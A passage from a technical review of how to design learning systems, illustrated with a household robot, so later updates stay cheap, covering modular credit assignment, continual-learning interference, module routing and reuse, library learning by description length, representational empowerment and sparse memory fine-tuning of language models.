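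To place a boundary, the designer therefore needs both a causal diagram and a forecast of which mechanisms will change and by how much. If there is no forecast, the causal boundary is the better default on this evidence, which comes from simulated pairs of variables.

### Sending corrections to one module at a time

Separate modules help little if an error in one leads to corrections in all of them. Ashby concluded that an adapting system must direct its corrections to the parts at fault. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues turned a similar requirement into a test for learning algorithms.

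Their example is a restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. Customers fall ill from the meat and leave angry reviews. The restaurant should replace the meat, but the complaints are no reason to change how it heats tortillas, a skill it also needs for quesadillas.

Chang and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic modularity. A system has static modularity if its mechanisms are algorithmically independent, which means that knowing the program for one does not help write a shorter program for another. It has dynamic modularity if the mechanisms are still independent after each round of learning, given their state before that round. This requires that the mechanisms start out independent and that the corrections be independent of each other, given the mechanisms and the events that led to the corrections.

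No program can compute algorithmic independence in general, so Chang and colleagues replaced it with a test on a diagram. The designer draws every quantity that the learning algorithm computes, with arrows showing which depend on which. The algorithm fails the test if some hidden intermediate quantity influences the corrections to two different decisions. The designer can apply this test before training anything.

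They used it to compare methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each state:

| Method | What can link the corrections | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The probabilities of all actions must add up to one | No |
| Temporal difference over several steps | Corrections to several decisions use the same sum of estimated returns | No |
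| Temporal difference over a single step | Two states in a sequence lead to the same next state | Yes, if the sequence has no such cycle |

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose a robot chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, tries the first and receives a penalty of 1. In the simplest version, the update lowers the first action's score by 0.4 times the step size and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.1 times the step size, even though the robot has tried neither.

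Temporal-difference methods estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward likely to follow from it. Apart from a discount on later rewards, the single-step correction is

reward + best estimated value in the next state − estimated value of the chosen action.

This correction applies only to the chosen action. Methods that look several steps ahead use one sum of later estimates to correct several decisions, so the corrections are no longer independent.

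An algorithm can meet the criterion and still lack dynamic modularity if its actions share weights. Q-learning and SARSA, two classic single-step methods, have dynamic modularity when they store their value estimates in a table with a separate column for each action. The deep Q-network (DQN) does not, because it uses one neural network to estimate the values of all actions. Chang and colleagues knew of only one existing neural method with dynamic modularity, the cloned Vickrey society (CVS), which gives each action a separate network. For each decision, the networks bid in an auction whose rules make it best for each network to bid its action's estimated value.

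The experiments used tasks with two or three decisions and a reward only at the end. After training, the researchers altered each task so that exactly one decision had to change. They compared CVS with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and with a version of PPO that had a separate network for each action. All three learned the original tasks at broadly similar speeds, but CVS adapted fastest in all nine altered tasks. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions had to change, where CVS was 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. The version of PPO with separate networks unlearned the two earlier, correct decisions and then had to relearn them.

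In a second experiment, the systems learned one task, then another that needed different actions, and then returned to the first. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but the PPO version with separate networks did as well as CVS. Separate networks were therefore enough to prevent this kind of forgetting, and independent corrections gave no further benefit.

The tasks were very small, and the theory guarantees independence only within a single update. With single-step learning, a reward at the end of a long sequence also reaches the early decisions slowly, because each correction passes information back by only one step. A designer may have to accept slower initial training to make later updates easier.

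### When separate modules reduce interference

Early evidence that changing goals might favour modules came from simulated evolution. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. When the goal was fixed, the networks did not separate into clear modules. When the goal alternated between finding patterns on both sides and finding one on either side, the networks evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the results, and only this final part had to change with the goal.

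This result may be fragile. Other researchers who repeated the neural-network experiment with a simpler selection method got tangled networks whether or not the goal changed. Clune and colleagues (2013) produced modular networks with a fixed goal by penalising connections, and these networks then adapted faster to a single change of goal. One possible explanation is that repeated switching between the same two goals can favour a tangled network that happens to suit that switch, while modules are more useful for new changes.

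Recent work suggests that the benefit also depends on how a network represents its tasks. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on task A, then task B, and then tested them on A again. In each task, each of six plants had one position on a circular dial for summer and another for winter. A fixed angle separated the two positions, so a network that had learned the angle could work out one position from the other. Task B used new plants, and its angle was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different.

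The researchers compared a single network of 50 recurrent units, whose activity at one step feeds into the next, with a modular network that had a separate module of 25 such units for each of two tasks. Both modules fed the same output layer. Each task's inputs went directly to its own module, so the modular network did not have to identify the task.

Korte and colleagues also multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Networks that start with large weights tend to learn without changing their internal representations much, so these stay high-dimensional, while networks that start with small weights tend to reorganise their representations into fewer dimensions. The researchers measured dimensionality as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the networks' internal activity.

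Both kinds of network learned each task almost perfectly. The difference appeared when they returned to task A:

| Internal representation | Tasks | Single network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional | Similar or different | Retains task A about as well as the modular network | Retains task A |
| Low-dimensional | Same angle | Performs about as well as the modular network | Retains task A |
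| Low-dimensional | Very different angles | Loses accuracy and shifts towards task B's rule | Retains task A with little interference |

In the low-dimensional case, the modular network also arranged its representations by task similarity. Tasks with the same angle used closely aligned directions, slightly different tasks used partly overlapping ones, and very different tasks used more separate ones. This pattern was weaker in the single network. At high dimensionality, the two architectures looked much alike. The findings held across different module sizes, input routings, connections between modules and network depths.

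Geometry helps explain the result. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, which is 0.5 in two dimensions but only 0.02 in fifty. Two tasks in a single network are therefore likely to use nearly independent directions if many dimensions are available, but likely to overlap if there are few and nothing separates the tasks.

Korte and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not prove that dimensionality itself is the cause, because the size of the initial weights also affects how training proceeds. They also tested only two tasks, in very small networks. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses the same experimental design and comes from many of the same researchers.

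Even a large network may forget old tasks if it has no modules. Qwen2.5 7B has thousands of units in each layer, yet on one test in the experiment by Yang and colleagues it lost more correct answers than it gained. A large network may still use relatively few directions for the tasks that matter, or its tasks may conflict for other reasons. Designers can test for forgetting by training the plain network on a sample of the expected updates and retesting it on its old tasks. If it still does well on them, separate modules will probably do little to prevent forgetting, although they may still make updates easier to check.

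### The cost of choosing the wrong module

A deployed system usually has to work out which modules a request needs, a step engineers call routing. If the robot's owner says "put it back where it was in the old flat", the robot may need the map, the list of preferences or both. Routing mistakes can outweigh the benefit of having modules.

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, include these mistakes in what they call the coordination cost. They derive the limit

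coordination cost ≤ ε_route × Δ_mis + ε_agg.

Here ε_route is the degree of routing error, Δ_mis is the extra prediction loss from using the wrong module, and ε_agg is the loss from combining modules' outputs badly. Modules lower the theoretical limit on total error only if the gains from separating conflicting tasks and combining compatible ones exceed the losses from misrouting and bad aggregation.

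Suppose that separate modules would prevent errors on 4% of the robot's requests. The router sends 5% of requests to the wrong module, which raises the chance of failure on those requests by 60 percentage points, and combining outputs causes errors on another 0.5% of all requests. Together, these problems add 0.05 × 60 + 0.5 = 3.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the modules still reduce it by 0.5 points. If the router misdirects 6% of requests instead, the added errors rise to 4.1 points and the single network is better.

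Designers can reduce this problem by improving the router or by making its mistakes less harmful. Yan and colleagues argue that a shared pretrained network helps make mistakes less harmful, because it gives every module a stable representation to work from. Their system, FlyGCL, keeps such a network fixed and adds small expert modules to it. Its router expands each input into a larger set of random features, a step loosely modelled on the smell system of fruit flies. The router directly calculates the best weights for choosing an expert instead of learning them through gradual training.

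In a simulation of smell learning with five experts, each expert was accurate on its own region of smells and poor elsewhere, so sending a smell to the wrong expert hurt accuracy. Routing among them still gave a final accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 19.2% for a single shared pathway. On four sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system reached final success rates of 79.1% to 94.5%, which were 49.5 to 58.8 percentage points above the best competing methods that did not store old examples. These results include the effect of routing mistakes, which suggests that the loss from coordinating experts can be tolerable, but they do not show how large that loss was.

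### Reusing modules instead of adding more

The safest way to prevent interference is to give every task a separate network, but then a new task cannot benefit from earlier ones. In Korte and colleagues' experiment, transfer from task A to task B was low in the modular network even when both tasks followed the same rule. Using separate networks also takes more memory with each added task.

In *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020) tried to protect what a system had learned from earlier tasks while still using it to learn new ones. They built image classifiers from seven modules in sequence. When a new task arrived, their system looked for the earlier task whose network already separated the new images best. It then trained several candidates, each keeping some of that network's early modules and replacing the rest with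 new ones. It added the best candidate's new modules to its library and never changed the old ones.

Restricting the search this way was essential because ten modules at each of seven positions give ten million possible combinations. The restricted search had only about seven to try, however many tasks came before. On a stream of 100 tasks, the system averaged 18 percentage points higher accuracy than separate networks and used less than half the memory.

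The benefit of reusing modules depended on how the tasks were related. In one short stream, the last task repeated the first but had much less training data. Reusing old modules raised accuracy on it by about 40 percentage points compared with a network trained on that task alone. On two standard benchmarks with ten quite distinct tasks and plenty of data, the system ended up with a separate network for each task. The search also added computation. Over the short streams, the most accurate version used about five times as much as separate networks, although it could train the candidates in parallel.

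The same experiments include a case where the boundary was in the wrong place. Veniat and colleagues assumed that related tasks would need the same early processing and differ mainly in their outputs, so their system could replace later modules but not the first one alone. In one stream, the last task repeated an earlier task of recognising handwritten digits, but with a different background colour. The system gained nothing from its earlier learning, while a much simpler method that replaced only the first layer gained about 40 percentage points. The simpler method did badly on most of the other streams, where it was wrong to assume that only the first layer needed to change.

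*MoRe* (2026) describes a way to find module boundaries from the data instead of fixing them in advance. The method assumes that the data come from layers of hidden factors, ordered from fundamental to specific, and that fundamental factors influence specific ones after a delay but never the reverse. Under certain mathematical conditions, this one-way influence is enough to identify the layers and their order.

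When new data arrive, the method first runs the old modules unchanged, scores how well each one's assumed structure still holds, and checks for variation that none of them can represent. It then adds candidate modules for that variation and trains a gate for each old and new module, which ends up either open or closed. The old modules stay frozen, except for a small adjustment to how the system aligns their outputs with the new data.

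In synthetic tests, this approach caused almost no forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced the correlation between true and recovered factors by up to 0.19. Every gate decision was correct in the simpler cases, but accuracy fell to 0.5 when old and new factors partly overlapped. A designer would most need the method in these overlapping cases, since separating factors that have nothing in common doesn't require an algorithm.

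The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers used *MoRe*'s representations of a model's internal activity to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems. With ten labelled examples, the best layer reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for a standard method of compressing data. The margins of error were about 4 and 3 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It disappeared with 50 examples.

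Reuse slows the growth in the number of modules but does not stop it. In an older design, the progressive neural network, each new network also takes inputs from all the earlier ones, so 100 tasks would create 4,950 pairs of linked networks. On the short streams, this design used more than three times as much memory as separate networks. The methods of Veniat and colleagues and *MoRe* grow more slowly, but both keep old modules even when new tasks do not need them. A robot that gains a module with every few chores will eventually have many unused ones, and requests could be misrouted to any of them. Its designers therefore need a rule for retiring modules. For example, they could remove any module that has handled no requests for a year, once they have checked that no other module depends on it.

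## Choosing abstractions that later learning can reuse

Information hiding limits how much of a system an update has to change, but if several modules contain the same piece of knowledge, the update still has to change each of them. Putting that knowledge in a shared abstraction lets a single change update them all.

Suppose the household robot has a ten-step routine for going through a door, which includes finding the handle and checking that nobody is behind the door. Five skills need this routine: fetching, tidying, vacuuming, delivering laundry and answering the doorbell. The designer can copy it into each skill, or store it once and have each skill call it.

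| | Steps to store | Edits per correction |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in each skill | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 |
| One shared copy and five calls | 10 + 5 = 15 | 1 |

If n skills use the same k-step routine, separate copies take nk steps in total, while a shared version takes k + n, counting one step for each skill's call to it. The shared version is shorter whenever (n − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 1, which is true of almost any routine that two or more skills use. Sharing also removes the risk of missing a copy during an update. If a routine has five copies and an engineer has a 95% chance of finding each one, there is a 23% chance that at least one will keep the old behaviour.

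### When sharing makes changes harder

A shared routine also spreads mistakes. Suppose the new owner wants the robot to close doors behind it, and an engineer adds that step to the shared routine. Tidying still works, but the robot can't close a door with both arms full of laundry, and when vacuuming it shuts the door on the cable. A worse mistake, such as turning the handle the wrong way, would break all five skills. With separate copies, the engineer could have changed one skill and left the other four alone. The engineer only has to edit a shared routine once, but then has to test every skill that uses it.

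Engineers often respond by adding exceptions, so that the robot doesn't close the door if it is carrying laundry, vacuuming, or being followed. Three yes-or-no conditions give the routine 8 possible versions, and six give it 64. At some point the shared routine becomes harder to change than five copies would have been.

In *The Wrong Abstraction*, Sandi Metz advises programmers to "prefer duplication over the wrong abstraction". The blog post *Repeat Yourself* adds that programmers are reluctant to discard an abstraction that took effort to create, and that removing it gets harder as more code depends on it. *Lessons from Sandi Metz* quotes her remedy of copying the shared code back into every place that calls it. Each skill can then drop the steps it doesn't need. This advice is based on programmers' experience rather than measurement.

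### Choosing a library by description length

Research on program libraries offers a way to calculate which routines are worth sharing. It uses description length, which is roughly the amount of code needed to write everything down. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) states the criterion plainly:

total description length = L(library) + Σᵢ L(programᵢ | library)

The first term is the length of the shared routines, and the second is the length of the programs written using them. The best library has the lowest total. If each step counts as one unit, sharing the door routine lowers the total from 50 to 15. Moving a ten-step routine that only one skill uses into the library would raise the total from 10 to 11, so it should stay in that skill.

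*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applies this criterion in a system that learns by writing programs. The system first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms to expose shared parts, and adds a part to its library if this lowers the total description length. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, partly on practice problems generated from the library.

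On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder built about 20 routines, many of which used earlier ones. It could then sort a list with a program of 5 function calls, which it found in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years. On text-editing tasks, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of test problems within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The initial learning typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

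Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of searching for a program as roughly b^d, where d is the number of calls in the program and b is the number of plausible functions at each step. With ten functions to choose from, a 32-call program is one of 10³² candidates. If adding 20 library routines shortens the program to five calls, b rises to 30, but there are only about 24 million candidates. Adding a thirty-first function that no program needs would make that search about 18% longer, so a library full of unused routines can make new tasks harder to learn.

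*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the criterion to ordinary Python code. Its method, Librarian, groups similar programs and uses a language model to rewrite each group in several ways with shared functions. Librarian rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps the remaining one with the shortest description. A second language model measures this length as −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the code, so natural-looking code counts as shorter than cryptic code of the same size.

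On ten collections of 30 competition programs, Librarian reduced the total description length by 47%. Library functions were used about five times on average, but 38% were used only once. The libraries also helped with new problems. On a set of simple drawing tasks, a version of the method solved 69.9%, compared with 49.3% for an earlier library-learning method. But Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that compression may not correlate with reuse.

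### Counting future programs

DreamCoder and Librarian compress programs that already exist, but a designer who wants later updates to take little work also cares about programs that nobody has written yet. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) propose including these future programs. They measure a single routine's value as its size multiplied by the number of programs, past and future, expected to use it.

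Suppose an eight-step vacuuming routine appears in six of the robot's programs, but the new owner has no carpets. A five-step routine for carrying fragile things appears in only two programs, but the designer expects 13 more to need it. If a routine's value is its number of steps times the number of programs that use it, the vacuuming routine is worth 48 and the carrying routine 10, counting only past programs. Adding the expected programs raises the carrying routine's value to 75, while the vacuuming routine's stays at 48.

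Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people look ahead in this way. In each of two experiments, 30 people built a series of patterns on a 10-by-10 grid and could save any intermediate pattern for later use. In one series, each pattern extended an earlier one, and an algorithm that compressed past solutions did nearly as well as possible. In the other, groups of four patterns shared a hidden component, and the patterns people saved most often compressed the whole series better than those saved by the algorithm or a language model. This suggests that people anticipated what later patterns would have in common. The study did not include an algorithm that makes such forecasts, so it doesn't show how to automate them.

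### Representational empowerment

Empowerment, a measure of how many different situations an agent can reliably bring about through its actions, offers another way to value an abstraction by its future use. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this measure to an agent's own knowledge instead of its surroundings. The agent would use computation up front to build a library that is easy to adapt, so that each later task would need less. This resembles valuing an agent by its possible successors, because the library's value depends on what it can become.

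In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) turned this proposal into a method and tested it. They distinguish the world from two kinds of knowledge about it. The task model, M, is the limited description an agent builds of its current environment, such as a map of the rooms and doors in one flat. The library, 𝓛, contains what the agent keeps for later environments, such as a general routine for going through doors.

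Let Z = (M, 𝓛) be the agent's knowledge, and let U be a sequence of T edits to it, such as adding, removing or refining an element. The edits produce new knowledge, Z_T. Representational empowerment is

max I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z),

where z is the agent's present knowledge and the maximum is over all probability distributions on edit sequences. The mutual information, I, measures how much the choice of edits tells an observer about the result. Its maximum is the capacity of the channel from edits to future representations. The mutual information also equals the variety of possible results minus the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the edits:

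I(U; Z_T | z) = H(Z_T | z) − H(Z_T | U, z).

If four edits lead reliably to four different results, the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The capacity is zero if all four edits lead to the same result, or if each leads to one of the four results at random, because the choice of edit then makes no difference. A single program that can generate any melody scores badly in Zhou and colleagues' account because small changes to it have unpredictable effects. A library scores well if the agent can change it in many ways and each change has the expected effect.

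Some changes, such as renaming a routine, alter the library without affecting what the agent can do. Dai and colleagues therefore also measure the capacity of the channel from edits to the goals that the agent achieves. In open-ended tasks, where nobody can list all the possible edits and goals, they use an approximate score for each candidate element σ:

V(σ) = q(σ) × Σ [p(g | M with σ) − p(g | M)] − λc(σ)

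Here q is the estimated chance that the element is valid. The sum covers sampled goals g that the agent can't yet achieve but might be able to with σ, and p is the agent's success rate on each goal in trials. The last term is a weight λ times c, the penalty for keeping the element.

In the planning experiment described below, λc was 0.5 for every element. Suppose q is 0.9 and a routine for opening any door raises success on three blocked goals by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The routine scores 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85, so the agent keeps it. A routine that opens only the bathroom door raises success on one goal by 0.5, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 and the agent discards it.

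The score rates elements one at a time, so it can undervalue those that are useful only together, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door. It also measures newly achievable goals, not how much work later updates take, so a designer has to assume that making more goals achievable will mean fewer or smaller changes to the library.

Information gain, a common alternative, measures how much a test is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the hall door opening inwards or outwards, and to its handle being brass or steel. Learning either fact yields one bit of information, but only the direction in which the door opens affects which goals the robot can achieve. Representational empowerment, when measured through goals, therefore assigns no value to learning what the handle is made of.

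### What people chose

In Dai and colleagues' first experiment, 70 adults tried to work out how flasks affected one another through properties such as temperature and weight. Each person completed four tasks of up to 20 steps. At each step, they chose a coarse, medium or fine description, which divided the hidden values into two, four or eight levels, then changed one property of one flask. Finer descriptions were noisier. At the end of each task, people reported the causal links and tried to bring certain properties to target levels.

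People chose medium in 43% of decisions, fine in 38% and coarse in 19%. From the first task to the last, the share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46%, while that of coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%. People who chose medium more often tended to achieve more goals (a correlation of 0.24), and people who chose fine more often tended to achieve fewer (−0.29).

Representational empowerment predicted people's choice of description better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did, but it added little to a model based on personal preferences and the tendency to repeat the last choice. That model improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 928 over random guessing. Adding representational empowerment improved it by about 12 more, and the median gain from adding it was near zero when the researchers varied their assumptions about what people believed at each step.

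These data are correlational, so they can't show that medium descriptions made people more successful. More capable people may have preferred them. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success, and people did not reliably do better on tasks where they used medium descriptions more than they usually did. The data also can't show that people calculate anything like representational empowerment.

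### Simulated agents and planning libraries

With simulated agents, the researchers could set the selection rule. They generated 30 random causal networks of ten variables, each with five training tasks and five new ones. Agents could make 1,000 interventions per task. The researchers scored them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links the agent finds. In the main comparison, medium descriptions were the most reliable.

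| Rule for choosing the description | Rule for choosing the intervention | F1 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.596 |
| Representational empowerment | Random | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.425 |
| Random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.376 |

Replacing the rule for choosing descriptions lowered F1 by 0.28 to 0.33, while replacing the rule for choosing interventions lowered it by 0.11 to 0.20. This is causal evidence that the choice of description matters. But agents that always used medium descriptions and intervened at random scored 0.708, so a designer who already knows the right granularity may gain nothing from the rule for choosing descriptions.

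The rule also failed in one of the conditions where it would have been most useful. It chose fine descriptions on 97% of decisions when they were the most reliable, but it still chose them on 91% of decisions when coarse descriptions were the most reliable. In the latter condition, agents using the rule had an F1 of only 0.139 on new tasks, compared with 0.520 for agents that always used coarse descriptions.

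In the third experiment, a language model proposed the abstractions for agents in two kinds of grid world. One was BabyAI, which has keys, doors and movable objects, and the other was a version of the video game Zelda. The proposals included concepts such as "locked" and actions such as picking up a key, and the agent kept those that were reliable and had a positive score. For the ablation, the researchers removed the score, so the agent kept every reliable proposal. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

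| Test | BabyAI, with score | BabyAI, without | Zelda, with score | Zelda, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next environment, before training on it | 51% | 20% | 24% | 7% |
| Earlier environments, after all training | 61% | 24% | 51% | 12% |
| New environments | 47% | 3% | 48% | 6% |

The selective agent kept a general routine for walking to an object and grabbing it. It discarded a routine for picking up the object at position (4, 2), even though that routine worked in its own tests. In BabyAI, the agent's library averaged 8.0 kilobytes, compared with 18.3 for WorldCoder, which keeps extending a single program that describes the environment. WorldCoder's success rate on one picking-up task reached about 69%, then fell to about 10% as edits for later tasks broke shared code that the earlier task relied on.

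The ablation shows that being selective helps a great deal, but not that this score is the best way to select. The researchers did not compare it with a simpler rule, such as dropping routines with few uses, and they describe the results as preliminary. In one new BabyAI environment, where the agent had to place two pairs of objects side by side, every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The score is reliable only to the extent that the practice goals represent future ones, and none of the practice goals involved a relation between two objects, so a concept such as "next to" could not receive a positive score.

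### Choosing the granularity

An abstraction is too coarse if it leaves out distinctions that later tasks need, and too fine if it includes details that those tasks don't share.

| | Too coarse | Too fine |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One "tidy" routine for every room | A separate routine for each door |
| Warning sign | Exceptions pile up, or skills work around the routine | Most routines have one user, and the same correction recurs |
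| Effect on updates | One edit needs tests in many skills | One correction needs many edits |
| Remedy | Split the routine or copy it back into the skills | Merge near-duplicates and turn fixed details into parameters |

LEGO-Prover was meant to build a library of reusable lemmas (small proved statements) for mathematical proofs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) questioned whether the system reused its lemmas at all, and *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) concluded that they were too specific to help with other problems.

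A library can also contain the right functions in a form that is hard to use. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote software libraries for 15 purposes, and other agents then wrote programs with them. The programs passed 84% to 87% of tests with any of the libraries or with none, so they differed mainly in how short and simple they were. On a scale that combines correctness and simplicity, the best agent-written libraries scored 48.9, established human-written ones 46.6 and no library 34.4. One model's libraries scored 31.2, which was worse than using no library.

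The researchers also examined 810 programs that were longer than necessary. In 64% of cases, the main cause was a function that the caller couldn't adapt to the task or that took too much code to use. Missing functions were the main cause in only 14%. One remedy is to sketch example programs that use the library before building it. When Orlanski and colleagues told a designing agent to do this and to test the library on other agents, its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, but the up-front cost also rose, from $4.51 to $8.24 per library.

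The right granularity can change as a library grows. *SkillLens* (2026) notes that overlapping skills make a larger library harder to maintain, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a maintenance cycle that refines, merges or sets aside skills and checks each change before accepting it. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) tested such maintenance on simulated household tasks, with a program that uses simple rules to merge duplicates, repair failing skills and retire useless ones. Adding the program to existing agents that search a library for skills raised their success rates by only 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points, but the maintenance needed almost no calls to a language model.

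In the door example, all five skills involve finding the handle, checking behind the door and opening it, so those steps belong in the shared routine. Whether to close the door afterwards depends on the task and the owner, so the designer can make closing a separate routine that each skill calls only when needed.

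## Keeping knowledge where it can be changed separately

An engineer can edit the robot's door routine without affecting how the robot recognises cups, because the routine is a separate piece of code. Most of what a neural network learns isn't stored separately in this way. Designers can separate knowledge by storing it in parts of the system that only some inputs use. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why this works and what its drawbacks are.

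### How a correction spreads

Let f(x) be a network's output for the input x, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient (the list of slopes) of this output instead of the loss. After a small training step on x, the output for another input x′ changes by about

Δf(x′) ≈ η × e × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

Here η is the step size and e is the error on x, the desired output minus the actual one (for a loss of half the squared error). The term in brackets is an inner product, found by multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results. It is zero if no weight influences both outputs. The further it is from zero, the more correcting the answer to x changes the answer to x′.

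A linear model multiplies each of the input's features by a weight and adds the results, so ∇f(x) is the list of features. Suppose such a model gives the robot the day of each rubbish collection as a number, with Monday as 1. The three features stand for "collection", "glass" and "paper", so the question about glass is (1, 1, 0) and the question about paper is (1, 0, 1). All three weights start at 1, so both answers are 2, or Tuesday.

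The council then moves the glass collection to Thursday. One training step with η = ½ raises the first two weights to 2, so the answer for glass becomes 4, which is correct. But the answer for paper rises to 3, because it also uses the "collection" weight. Correcting paper back to 2 lowers glass to 3.5, and the remaining error halves with each further correction. If the two questions shared no features, correcting glass would not change the answer for paper.

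Separate features have a price, which appears when the council moves both collections to Thursday but the robot hears only about glass.

| Answer after the correction to glass | Shared "collection" feature | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | Right | Right |
| Paper, if only glass has moved | One day out | Right |
| Paper, if both have moved | One day out | Two days out |

The overlap that can cause side effects also produces useful generalisation. Without it, the robot would have to learn the new day again for an owner who asks about "bottles" instead of "glass".

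In ordinary language models, the weights used for different inputs overlap a great deal. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that every weight in a standard feed-forward layer helps to process every token (a word or word fragment), so changing any of them can alter the response to any later input. LoRA, a popular kind of adapter, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, but these still act on every input, so training them can have the same effect.

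### Training a few memory slots at a time

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table. Each row, or slot, contains a key and a value, both learned lists of numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the k keys that have the largest inner products with it, and converts those scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes the corresponding values in those proportions to produce its output. A slot that the layer doesn't read has no effect on the output, so its value receives no gradient.

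*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) puts a memory of one million slots in the middle of a language model with 1.3 billion weights. For each token, the model does four lookups, each retrieving 32 slots. Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer splits each key into two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves combine into a million keys, but the search scores only the 2,000 halves.

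Reading few slots was not enough to prevent forgetting. When the researchers trained every slot that a batch of text used, the model still lost earlier knowledge, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore trained only the slots that were unusually important to the new text. They ranked them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

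score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches drawn from ordinary pretraining text, and b(i) is how many of those read slot i. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the current batch's reads and is read by 900 background batches, while another accounts for 1% and is read by only 9. The second slot scores about 22 times as high, so the program trains it first.

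In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with a batch of paraphrases for each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method trained only 500 memory slots per step, yet the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods. The model also forgot less with the sparse method when it learned from a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

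Part of the sparse method's advantage came from its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser that suited it best, and a simpler optimiser further reduced forgetting in the sparse method. They report that the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimiser, so the sparse updates account for some of the difference.

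*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on an existing model with half a billion weights. They added memory to three of its layers and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Method | Weights trained per step | Medical exam accuracy | General trivia accuracy | Perplexity |
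|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 1.4 million | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 9 million | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 494 million | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method again forgot very little, but it learned only about half as much as the others this time. We can't tell from the table how much LoRA would have forgotten if its training had stopped at the same modest gain. The result also depended on the rule for choosing slots. With TF-IDF, the same design gained only 0.2 percentage points on the medical questions. The 2.5 points in the table came from a rule that compares how often the model reads each slot on the batch and on the background text. In earlier experiments by the same four researchers (Goyal and colleagues), which of two similar rules worked better depended on the dataset.

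Adding memory to a finished model also takes extra resources up front. It made this model about 10% larger, and the new layers needed training on 50,000 chat responses before they could learn anything medical. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the original feed-forward layers instead of supplementing them, perplexity rose by about 26% and trivia accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points.

Both studies used small models. Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they acknowledge that a searchable document store is the natural solution for that today. They hope sparse updates will help with skills such as coding, where useful experience is harder to look up.

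### Experts that an owner can remove

Some updates have to remove the influence of a whole body of data. Suppose a hotel chain lets the robot's maker train on its housekeeping manuals for three years and then withdraws permission. If the manuals influenced every weight, the maker may have to retrain the robot without them.

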